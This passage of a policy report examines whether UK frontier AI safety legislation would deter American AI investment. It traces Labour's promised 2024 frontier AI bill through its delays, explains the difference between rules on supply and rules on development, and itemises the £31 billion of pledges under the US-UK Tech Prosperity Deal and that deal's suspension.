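# US AI investment and safety rules for frontier AI developers in the United Kingdom

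## What Britain wants from US AI companies and what safety rules would require

Since 2023, British governments of both main parties have wanted the large American AI companies to build data centres, open offices and release their newest products in the UK. They have also wanted some assurance that the most powerful of those products are safe. Ministers have often treated these aims as conflicting, and the law on the most powerful systems that Labour promised in 2024 has still not appeared. Whether the aims do conflict depends on what a safety rule would require, whom it would apply to, and why a given company came to Britain.

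Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single one can write software and answer medical questions. The worry about them is systemic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society, for example through cyberattacks, weapons or loss of human control. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, are mostly American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the company Elon Musk founded as xAI all have their headquarters in the United States, and their main rivals are Chinese. A British rule for frontier developers would therefore apply mostly to American firms, even if Parliament worded it neutrally.

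### Capital, access and goodwill

Inward investment here means data centres, offices and research staff that foreign companies pay for. In September 2025 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others pledged £31 billion of it, mostly for AI infrastructure, alongside a technology agreement between the UK and US governments, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. A UK government press release from the same month, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, gives a record total of £2.9 billion, but this counts private investment in British AI companies. The average deal was £5.9 million, which is the size of a start-up's funding round rather than the price of a data centre.

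Offices cost much less than data centres and create different kinds of jobs. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, describes Anthropic taking office space for 800 people in London and OpenAI expanding its research hub there.

Model access is a separate issue, meaning whether and how soon people and public bodies in a country can use or test a new model. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, based much of his case against a British law on model access. He argued that Britain relies on American companies for the most advanced AI systems and should not put that supply at risk, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). If these systems became harder to get, hospitals, banks and programmers would lose out, as would any public body that wanted to examine a model before criminals got hold of it.

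Britain also wants Washington's goodwill on trade and security. On trade, Kirkwood describes talks stalled over Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax, a levy on the British revenues of large online platforms, while the US threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. On security, the US government can decide who may use American models, so Britain can lose access to a frontier model without passing any law. On 12 June 2026, the US issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

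Britain can lose one of these benefits without losing the others, although politicians tend to group them together. A company can keep a large London office while holding a product back from British users, or sell to every bank in the City from servers in Iowa. Evidence that a rule would deprive Britain of one benefit is therefore not evidence that it would deprive Britain of the others.

### Google DeepMind

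Google DeepMind is an exception among frontier developers. It began in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, a Californian research group, in 2023. It develops Gemini, Google's family of frontier models, so Britain can say that it hosts frontier AI research.

Alphabet, Google's parent, controls DeepMind. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 cover the British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited. Its turnover was £1,325 million, all of it payment for research from other companies in the Alphabet group, which also employ its workforce. The directors list changing laws, which could bring new regulatory costs, among the main risks to the business. Their only example is the transfer of personal data between the EU and the UK, and they do not mention AI safety rules.

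In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave up running the company day to day and became its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and the development of Gemini, and reports to Alphabet's chief executive (Hürriyet Daily News, *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*). *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a shift of leadership from London to California. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the change followed delays to models and several prominent departures. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so such a law could not have prompted the change.

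The company still has a close relationship with the British state. In a December 2025 partnership, it promised to open an automated research laboratory in the UK in 2026 and to work with the government on making AI decisions easier to interpret, Fortune (2025) reported. British scientists were to get priority access to its AI tools, according to City AM. This access is a privilege that the company grants and can presumably withdraw.

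### The law as it stands

Britain has no statute specific to AI. Its approach goes back to a white paper (a formal statement of policy) that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government put before Parliament on 29 March 2023, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Ministers set out five principles:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable
- people should be able to find out when a system is in use and how it reaches its decisions
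- systems should treat people fairly
- somebody should be clearly answerable for each system
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

They created no AI regulator and no new legal duties. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, were to apply the principles within their own fields. Ministers expected to require those regulators to have "due regard" to the principles later, if experience showed a need.

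Investment was part of the reasoning from the start. In her foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that the approach would be a strong incentive for overseas AI businesses to set up in Britain. But in the same document the government accepted that clear and consistent regulation can support investment, and recorded complaints from industry that the lack of AI rules that apply across sectors was causing uncertainty.

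*AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that Labour kept the arrangement after it won power in 2024. In November 2025, the technology minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that "AI is already regulated in the UK", according to *AI regulation in the UK*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird. She was right about many uses of AI. For example, a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants is still subject to financial regulation and equality law.

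The difficulty is further up the supply chain. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Conservative UK government's response to the consultation on its white paper, ministers conceded that general-purpose systems do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. In their example, a fictional accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's model, and the tool discriminates. The law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, though it is the party least able to find or fix the fault. The gap is wider for systemic risk, because it is hard to say which sector regulator is responsible for a model that helps an amateur make a weapon.

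Ministers concluded that every country would eventually need binding rules for the developers of the most capable systems. But they would legislate only if voluntary measures and existing powers looked inadequate, and if a law could reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition. They suggested deciding who was covered by combining the amount of computing power used in training with tests of a model's capabilities, which would have confined the duties to a small number of companies.

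### What a safety rule might demand

"Regulation" in this debate can mean anything from a company publishing a page on its website to a company needing a licence. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including American state laws and bills, the EU's code of practice and voluntary codes. The duties in these frameworks and in licensing proposals can be roughly ranked from lightest to heaviest.

1. Publish a safety policy. The company sets out which severe harms it looks for, how it assesses them and what it will do about them. All nine frameworks include this, often with leave to black out commercial secrets. It asks little that is new: before Britain's AI summit in November 2023, seven frontier companies published such policies at the government's request.

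2. Report incidents. The company tells an authority when something goes badly wrong, such as the theft of a model. New York's law sets a limit of 72 hours, while California and the EU vary the deadline with the severity of the event.

3. Submit models for testing. Outside experts examine a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, ideally before release. In Britain the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, already does this by agreement with companies. Compulsory outside evaluation dropped out of the California and New York bills before they became law, but Illinois kept it.

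4. Obtain approval before release. Here an authority can say no. OpenAI itself called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. In the spring of 2026 the White House briefly explored reviewing the most capable models before release, then settled in June for a voluntary scheme.

The last step, requiring approval, is the biggest because only approval gives the state a veto. It also requires somebody to judge that a model is safe enough, and in 2024 the UK government doubted that available techniques could justify calling any system "safe". A testing duty need not raise that problem, since the company could release the model whatever the testers found. But a testing law that barred release until the testers had finished, and set them no deadline, would work much like a licence.

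### How a rule could put investors off

Safety rules could most obviously affect investment through the direct cost of staff, lawyers and evaluations. For the less demanding rules, this cost is probably too small to matter to companies that pledge billions for buildings, especially if they already do the same work to comply with California's law. A British duty with its own definitions and forms would cost more than one that accepted the Californian paperwork.

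Delay could hurt developers more. They compete to release more capable systems, and a new model may lead the field only briefly, so a few weeks of testing could mean lost sales. But if a developer releases on time everywhere else, British users have to wait for the model and the company loses only British sales, which gives it little reason to cancel a data centre.

Legal uncertainty affects investment over a longer period, because a company planning a building that will run for decades has to guess at future law as well as understand current law. This is a reason to avoid vague or discretionary powers, but also to avoid leaving a bill permanently pending.

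Retaliation by another government need not depend on how much a rule costs companies. Washington might object on principle even to a rule that costs them little. The Trump administration has already opposed AI rules in its own states. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules, and an order that December created a task force to challenge state laws in court, as CSIS recounts. It would not be surprising if the administration treated a foreign government the same way. Still, the 100% tariff threat was about digital taxes, and expecting the same response to safety rules is an extrapolation. Washington has also been moving towards doing its own testing, through agreements that give a federal body access to models from five leading developers before release.

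### Rules on supply and rules on development

How much this deters investment depends heavily on what triggers the duty to test. Suppose an American company trains a model in a data centre in the north of England and sells it to British banks, and Parliament then makes testing compulsory.

Parliament could write a rule on development, which would apply to anyone who trains or runs a model inside the UK, or a rule on supply, which would apply to anyone who offers a model to users in the UK, wherever it was built. A company could escape a development rule by moving its data centre to Norway, and still serve British banks over the internet. Under a supply rule, a company that moved would still have to comply or leave the British market.

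A rule on supply costs a company the same however much it has invested in Britain, so it gives no direct reason to build elsewhere. But a company might stop offering its models to British customers to avoid complying. A rule on development gives companies a reason to move their servers abroad, while British users carry on using the same untested model. On the face of it, a government worried mainly about losing data centres ought to prefer a rule on supply.

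Even a rule on supply gives companies a slight reason to stay out of Britain, because fines are easier to collect from a company with staff and property in the country. It also applies to products made in America by Americans, so it is the more likely of the two rules to annoy the US government. It does not cover a model that a company trains and keeps for its own use, although theft or loss of control could happen before any release.

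The white paper did not change the territorial reach of British law, because it created no new duties. By 2024 ministers were saying they would assess the "need for extraterritorial reach" if they did impose new duties. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it powers over AI companies anywhere in the world. Such powers would still apply to a company that moved to Norway.

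Investors would also react differently depending on why they came. A company that wants British customers would face a rule on supply wherever it put its servers, so it would weigh the cost of complying against the British revenue it would lose by leaving. Leaving would make sense only if the duty were very heavy or the market very small.

A company looking for cheap power is much more mobile. It compares electricity prices and waiting times for grid connections across several countries. A rule on development could decide its choice between two similar sites, though a rule on supply should hardly affect it. Some of these investors, such as CoreWeave, rent out computing capacity and leave the training of frontier models to their customers. A safety rule might not apply to them unless Parliament extended it to computing providers, as California's legislature tried to do in a bill that the governor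 vetoed in 2024.

Companies that come for skilled staff have fewer places to go. London has researchers in large part because DeepMind grew there, and FutureSearch describes rivals poaching them aggressively. Those researchers can start a training run on computers in another country, so the drafters of a rule on development would have to decide whether it applied based on where the computers are or where the researchers work. A company could avoid a rule based only on the computers' location by moving its computing abroad, and still keep its London office. If the rule depended on where the researchers work, Google DeepMind would have the most British work subject to it. The drafters would then also have to decide whether the developer of Gemini is the British company that sells the research or the American one that buys it.

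## The frontier AI bill promised in 2024

In the July 2024 general election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This went further than the Conservative policy of legislating only if voluntary measures looked inadequate. According to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, had said that February that AI companies would have to tell the government when they planned to build a system above a certain level of capability, run safety tests on it and share the test data.

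Labour won, and Kyle became secretary of state at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That month's King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, promised to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The law firm Pinsent Masons said the accompanying briefing paper gave no details. The Stack's *Labour sets out cybersecurity rules, but fails to introduce 'AI Bill'* reported that Conservatives complained of a "mystery bill" that would create months of uncertainty and lose the country jobs and investment.

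### What the bill would have required

Kyle spent much of the rest of 2024 reassuring the companies. According to the trade magazine Computing, he told them the law would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which every interest group adds its own clause. It would only make the companies' voluntary agreements with the government legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute (AISI's name at the time) into an arm's-length body, which the state funds but ministers do not run. On 6 November, the day after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, Kyle repeated both points at a Financial Times conference and said the law would come within a year. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* quotes the newspaper's report.

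The agreements were commitments that leading developers had made at AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Kyle told MPs on 3 December that he was "merely putting it on to a statutory footing" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He said twice that he would not change the existing level of regulation, which he called "incredibly important to the sector". Hersey (2024), in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*, concluded that developers would face no tougher conditions on testing.

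The Guardian later described a short bill that sounds more demanding. It would have required companies to hand over large models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, for AISI to test. The two accounts can both be right, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already let the institute examine models before release. A legal duty to do so would have changed little for them as long as they cooperated, but it would have mattered if one of them stopped or if another company never gave the institute access.

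On 21 November 2024, Lord Vallance, the science minister, promised the House of Lords binding requirements, but when peers asked about mandatory safety testing, he said that the voluntary model was "the correct one" (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, 2024). He may have meant only that cooperation worked better than compulsion. But if testing was to stay voluntary, it is unclear what the bill would have required companies to do beyond publishing their safety policies and following them.

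In these appearances, neither Kyle nor Vallance gave a threshold for which models the law would cover or a penalty for companies that refused, and neither said whether AISI could hold up a release after a bad result. Vallance said the law would concentrate on "systems that are coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today", which makes a threshold harder to write.

They also did not say where the duties would apply. The manifesto and the King's Speech referred to companies that "develop" models. That wording suggests a rule on development and, read literally, would have left out models trained in America. When Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, raised the problem of companies moving work offshore, Vallance agreed that it was "a crucial area to look at" and said that Britain was working with international partners.

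The idea that there would be only a "handful of companies" began to look doubtful in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a model that seemed to need less energy than its rivals. Vallance told MPs to expect "more than a handful" of developers of large language models as a result, according to a UK Parliament transcript. A law that makes a few companies' voluntary commitments binding has no obvious way to deal with a new company that has made none.

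### The Paris declaration and the first delay

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration at a summit in Paris that called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Vallance gave the same reasons in a written answer two weeks later (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and another minister repeated them almost word for word in a letter that July (Twycross, 2025).

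Downing Street denied that it was following Trump. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said. He added that the declaration did not reflect British "policy positions on opportunity and security", as LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* reported.

This was ostensibly a complaint that the declaration didn't cover security in enough depth, and Britain did sign other agreements in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability. But ministers never identified the words they objected to. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked Vallance which words he had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her (Hansard, 2025). UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly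 because it left room to work closely with American partners.

The declaration was a statement of principles, so signing it would have cost investors nothing. If the UK had an unstated reason for refusing, it was more likely a wish to keep Washington's goodwill. At the same summit, US vice-president JD Vance had warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

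On 11 February, the day of the refusal, Vallance gave evidence in London to the committee that had questioned Kyle in December. An MP asked whether Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety had affected the drafting of the bill. Vallance replied, "There is no Bill at the moment," and said there were only discussions about what it might look like.

The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) appeared on 24 February and relied on three anonymous Labour sources. Ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas but now did not expect it to reach Parliament before the summer. A senior source said it was "properly in the background", with "no hard proposals". Another said a version had existed for months but was now in doubt because of Trump, and that ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

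### How the plan grew and then lapsed

By early June, Kyle wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would cover copyright as well as safety, and it would take at least another year, according to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025). He had earlier promised the industry that the bill would not be loaded with other measures. But the government was stuck in a dispute with the Lords over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out, and a government source told the newspaper that the bill could be used to settle it.

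After that, ministers said less and less about the bill. Chris Bryant told the Commons on 25 June, "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In September the prime minister, Keir Starmer, replaced Kyle with Liz Kendall, and *The stakes are too high*, in PoliticsHome, urged her to deliver the promised bill. By 17 November the government could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Politico's Tom Bristow then reported that the bill looked very unlikely, and Kendall all but confirmed this in early December, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025).

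In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* that rules for the "vast majority" of AI systems should apply where people use them. Labour had always said this, and the promised bill was meant to cover only the exceptions. Narayan gave no timetable for dealing with those, but said the government would act if the evidence justified it.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. Starmer was then facing the toughest political test of his premiership, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). His government instead offered a Regulating for Growth Bill, with powers to let businesses test new products under controlled conditions (Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026*). Those powers would help companies that use AI and find that existing rules hold them back, but would place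 no duties on frontier developers.

A week later an MP asked Narayan to move beyond non-binding agreements. Narayan pointed to existing rules on the use of AI, new powers over chatbots that produce illegal content, and the work of AISI (Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). When the Lords asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister cited the growth bill and AISI again (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

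Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister four days later and abolished DSIT while appointing his first cabinet. Kendall left the government. Burnham also sacked Kyle, who had become business secretary, according to headlines beside *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* (Young, 2026). AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The business department took on frontier and emerging technologies, and the culture department took on online safety (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

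Burnham's ministers said they wanted to spread technology policy across government rather than isolate it in one department. Ball thought they might have spread AI policy so thinly that nobody could take control of it. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). Any new frontier AI bill would probably need agreement between the Cabinet Office, which has the testers, and the business department, which is responsible for attracting investment.

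### Did investment kill the bill?

Worry about investment probably helped delay the bill in early 2025, but it was hard to separate from worry about Trump. It does not by itself explain the delay over the following year and a half.

Some of the other explanations rely on events that came too late to account for the first delay. The copyright dispute was already running in February 2025, but the Guardian described it then as separate from the safety bill. Kyle tied the simpler problem to the harder one only in May, when he told the Commons that a "comprehensive" bill should deal with AI and copyright together. The bill had already slipped twice when Kyle left DSIT in September 2025. His departure probably made a revival less likely, since Kendall had not made his promises. Burnham's reorganisation came two months after a King's Speech that left the bill out. Public opinion does not explain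 the delay either, since 88% of people in a March 2025 survey said the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

The lack of firm proposals is a better candidate, because it was there from the beginning. The consultation that was meant to settle the details kept receding:

- In November 2024 Vallance promised an "extensive consultation" as part of the bill.
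- In January 2025 the government said it would publish one "shortly", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).
- In February it was coming "in due course", and in April "later this year".
- In July a minister told the Lords that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.
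- In January 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that neither a consultation nor a draft had appeared (Hansard's *Superintelligent AI*).

The policy was difficult as well as slow, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had warned that getting the bill right would be complex. Vagueness can cause delay, but it can equally be a sign that ministers have lost enthusiasm. If a version of the bill had existed for months, as one of the Guardian's sources said, ministers could have put it out for consultation with the hard questions marked as open, as governments often do.

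The Guardian reported in June that ministers had chosen to wait and align with the Trump administration because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Alignment with Trump and appeal to AI companies are worth separating as motives, though the report combined them. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, asked whether the delay was a response to criticism of European rules by Vance and Elon Musk. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes media accounts that linked the change of direction to Britain's hope of avoiding US tariffs.

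Trump's return to office explains the timing better than the companies' interest in light rules does. Kyle was still promising the law the day after Trump's election, and the government was still promising to consult on it in January. By 11 February, three weeks after Trump took office, there was "no Bill". The companies' interest had not changed much over those months, but the American government had. Ministers may still have worried about investment, if they expected an annoyed White House to discourage American companies from building in Britain.

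The companies did visibly affect what the bill would contain. Between February and December 2024, Kyle moved from a plan for developers to declare their most capable systems in advance to a promise that nothing would get stricter. He had settled on the lighter version before Trump took office. By April 2025, Vallance had an unusual aim for a safety law: he wanted proposals that would "incentivise investment and innovation".

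The evidence that the bill would have driven investment away is weak. Neither Guardian report names a company that had threatened to build elsewhere. According to Vallance, companies committed £63 billion to Britain, including £24.3 billion for AI, at an investment summit in October 2024, three months after the King's Speech. He said business leaders there had told ministers that some guidelines would help, because companies lacked the certainty to go ahead.

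These were pledges, and Kit Malthouse, a Conservative former minister, reminded Kyle that such announcements often "never quite transpire". The companies may also have known how light the bill would be, but the promise of a law did not stop them from making the pledges. The first delay came seven months before the September 2025 technology agreement with the United States, so the agreement cannot have caused it, although ministers may have been hoping for something like it. Peter Mandelson, the ambassador in Washington, had reportedly drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment.

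In February 2025 Camrose told the Lords that uncertainty about the bill was creating "real challenges for AI labs and their customers" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He had a party interest in saying so, but if he was right, ministers who wanted to reassure investors would have done better to publish the short bill or openly abandon it. They did neither for more than a year.

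## The US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal

On 16 September 2025, seven months after the first delay to the frontier AI bill, the British government announced £31 billion of investment pledges, nearly all from US companies. Ministers had been anxious not to deter this kind of investment. On 18 September, during Donald Trump's state visit, the British and US governments signed a memorandum of understanding at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. The memorandum states their intentions but creates no legal obligation.

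Politicians and newspapers use the name "Tech Prosperity Deal" for both the memorandum and the pledges, but the memorandum does not mention the pledges or give any company permission to build. When the US government suspended the deal that December, it suspended only the memorandum.

### What the governments signed

The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technologies. Much of the AI part is about joint research, for example on medicines and fusion energy, but a few lines relate to regulation and trade.

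The governments said they intended to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", without defining them. Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* reports its lawyers' view that the deal could shape how British law develops. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) found that the deal did not commit either government to specific changes in its laws or trade rules. Both views can be right, because even though no court could enforce the phrase, an American official could still cite it against a British minister who proposed a frontier AI bill.

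The two countries intend to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". This nominally covers British products as well as American ones. Britain has Arm, whose designs form part of Nvidia's chips, but American companies sell far more of the stack.

The memorandum also covers the two governments' testing bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They are to work towards best practice in measuring models and setting standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The White House said in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that this "strengthens and refocuses" their partnership. Neither body has to share its results, accept the other's, or test any model before release. Still, if Britain made testing compulsory, common methods would make it easier for a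 developer to satisfy both governments with one set of tests.

Neither government committed money, and either can leave by giving notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. Under its most consequential clause, the memorandum becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a tariff agreement the two countries had reached in principle that May. Cooperation on AI therefore depended from the start on trade talks about beef, steel and medicines.

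### The £31 billion of pledges

The government's announcement, UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, gives these amounts:

| Company | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | AI infrastructure and running costs, including a supercomputer at Loughton, Essex, with the British firm Nscale | Four years |
| Google | £5 billion | Capital spending, research and engineering, including Google DeepMind and a data centre at Waltham Cross, Hertfordshire | Two years |
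| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Data centre capacity and operations, including a site in Scotland with the British firm DataVita | Not given |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Its UK business, including new research teams | To 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire | Not given |
| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centres, including over £100 million for an expansion west of London | Not given |
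| Scale AI | £39 million | A larger European headquarters in London | Two years |
| Nvidia | Not given | Capital for start-ups, and 120,000 chips deployed with partners | Not given |
| OpenAI | Not given | Stargate UK, a data centre project with Nscale and Nvidia | Not given |

The listed sums come to about £31.4 billion, so the total seems to include nothing for Nvidia or OpenAI. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, credits Nvidia with £11 billion, which would bring the total to about £42 billion. The most likely explanation is that much of Nvidia's figure is the value of chips that other companies on the list would buy. The government attributed the £31 billion to American firms, but AI Pathfinder is based in Britain.

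Not all of the pledged money was new or meant for building. In the largest case, Microsoft's, only half of the pledge was for cloud computing and AI infrastructure, according to The Standard's *Trumps UK visit lands AI pharma and nuclear pledges*. The rest presumably includes the cost of running a business that already had 6,000 British employees.

Google's £5 billion pledge includes research at Google DeepMind. If Google counted everything that Alphabet companies already pay DeepMind for research, two years of those payments at the 2024 rate would make up more than half of the pledge.

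Salesforce was extending a five-year, $4 billion programme announced in 2023. CoreWeave's pledge was on top of £1 billion from the previous year, but it too covers operations as well as construction. If the infrastructure half of Microsoft's pledge is about £11 billion, the infrastructure pledges come to roughly £14 billion without Google's, and at most £19 billion if all of Google's money is counted. The announcement also mentioned Amazon's £8 billion and Oracle's $5 billion, both promised earlier, but left them out of the total.

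Google's data centre at Waltham Cross is the clearest example of a completed project, but it opened at the time of the announcement, so Google must have planned and largely built it before the memorandum existed. In late 2026 it is too early to judge most of the other pledges, since Microsoft's covers four years and Salesforce's runs to 2030. The government gave no completion dates for the data centres at Loughton, in Scotland or in Northamptonshire, so there is no deadline to judge them against. Scale AI's target is unusually easy to check, since it pledged to quadruple its staff by the end of 2026. In October 2026 Kirkwood reported that companies had abandoned some of the pledges, citing OpenAI's withdrawal, and that the public largely opposed the data centres on which the deal relied.

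Building delays may be a bigger obstacle than regulation. In July 2026, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons trade committee, passed on complaints that years could go by before "a spade could enter the ground". He wrote in *Build, don't beg* that capital is available now but Britain is often not ready for it.

### Why Washington suspended it

On 16 December 2025, British officials confirmed that the US had paused the memorandum. US officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, its Digital Services Tax and its restrictions on food, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) lists rules on industrial goods as another complaint, and quotes an American statement that invoked Section III of the memorandum, which ties its start to the tariff agreement.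 Washington could therefore pause the memorandum without giving notice that it was leaving, by saying that the wider talks had not progressed far enough.

The Digital Services Tax is the simplest of these disputes. Since April 2020, Britain has charged 2% on the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax applies only to groups that earn more than £500 million from these services worldwide, with more than £25 million of that from British users. The government argued that the companies pay tax on their profits in one place and create value in another. According to Kirkwood, the first Trump administration replied that the tax discriminated against American firms such as Google and Amazon.

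During the trade talks in the spring of 2025, the British government drew up proposals to charge US companies less digital tax and spread the tax over more firms, so that it raised as much as before, according to Sylhet Mirror's *US puts £31bn tech 'prosperity deal' with Britain on ice*. But the autumn Budget left the tax unchanged, and City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* linked the deal's suspension to that decision.

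The online safety dispute is about the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has been able to enforce those duties since 17 March 2025, TechInformed reports. Industry has complained that the act could force companies to weaken encryption. During the talks, British officials promised to review how the act was enforced. Britain also lowered tariffs on some American food products, including beef, but kept its farming standards. Ministers insisted in December that digital regulation and tax were not up for negotiation.

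Talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Kirkwood cites, but without agreement on the tax or online safety. But the deal was still "paused" on 8 May, when Chris Bryant, by then trade minister, updated MPs, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026). That month the business group BritishAmerican Business reviewed the tariff agreement and found little progress on non-tariff barriers (*UK US Economic Prosperity Deal One Year Progress Review*).

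In April Trump threatened a "big tariff" on Britain over its digital services tax, according to Lacey (2026) in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*. In June he threatened a 100% tariff on any country with such a tax. Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that Andy Burnham's new government was willing to discuss the tax by August, after Washington warned that the threat was "not a bluff". The government said a global arrangement would eventually replace the tax.

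In a letter of 21 September, published in Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), campaigners asked Burnham to keep the digital services tax and extend it to AI companies. By October, only part of the technology deal was back under negotiation.

### Frontier safety was not among the complaints

None of Washington's public complaints about Britain in this dispute concerned the safety of frontier models. One of the fuller lists is in *UK trade with the US* (2026), which the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, gave in evidence to MPs in July 2026. CCIA had every reason to include anything that bothered its members. It reported that American officials and politicians had raised concerns about the Digital Services Tax, the enforcement of Britain's 2024 competition law for digital markets, and powers that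 might weaken encryption.

The closest thing to a US demand on safety rules was aimed at the European Union. The Centre for European Reform (2025), a think tank, wrote that Trump appeared to want Europe to weaken its AI Act and other digital laws. It thought London had made concessions on many of Trump's points, partly by publicising its decisions not to follow the EU.

The lack of a US complaint about British AI safety rules is weak evidence that Washington would tolerate a safety law, because Britain had no such law to complain about and American officials may have raised the subject in private. The episode does undermine the hope that Britain could protect its standing in Washington by going without a law. By December 2025 Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration and let its frontier AI bill stall, but the US still suspended the technology deal over taxes, online content and food.

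A future UK frontier safety law could still become a US trade complaint. In February 2025 Trump warned in a memorandum that the US would investigate taxes and regulations it considered discriminatory against American firms, and punish them with tariffs. The Digital Services Tax is neutrally worded, but its thresholds mean that it applies mostly to large American companies, and the same would be true of a frontier safety law. The law might be less exposed because it would raise no revenue and its duties could resemble those in California, but critics in Washington could still argue that it was discriminatory.

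### Source-code clauses and compulsory testing

Britain could also limit its own options by signing a digital trade agreement, which it is negotiating with the United States. Unlike the memorandum, such agreements are normally binding. CCIA argued for one because the memorandum does not deal with regulatory barriers.

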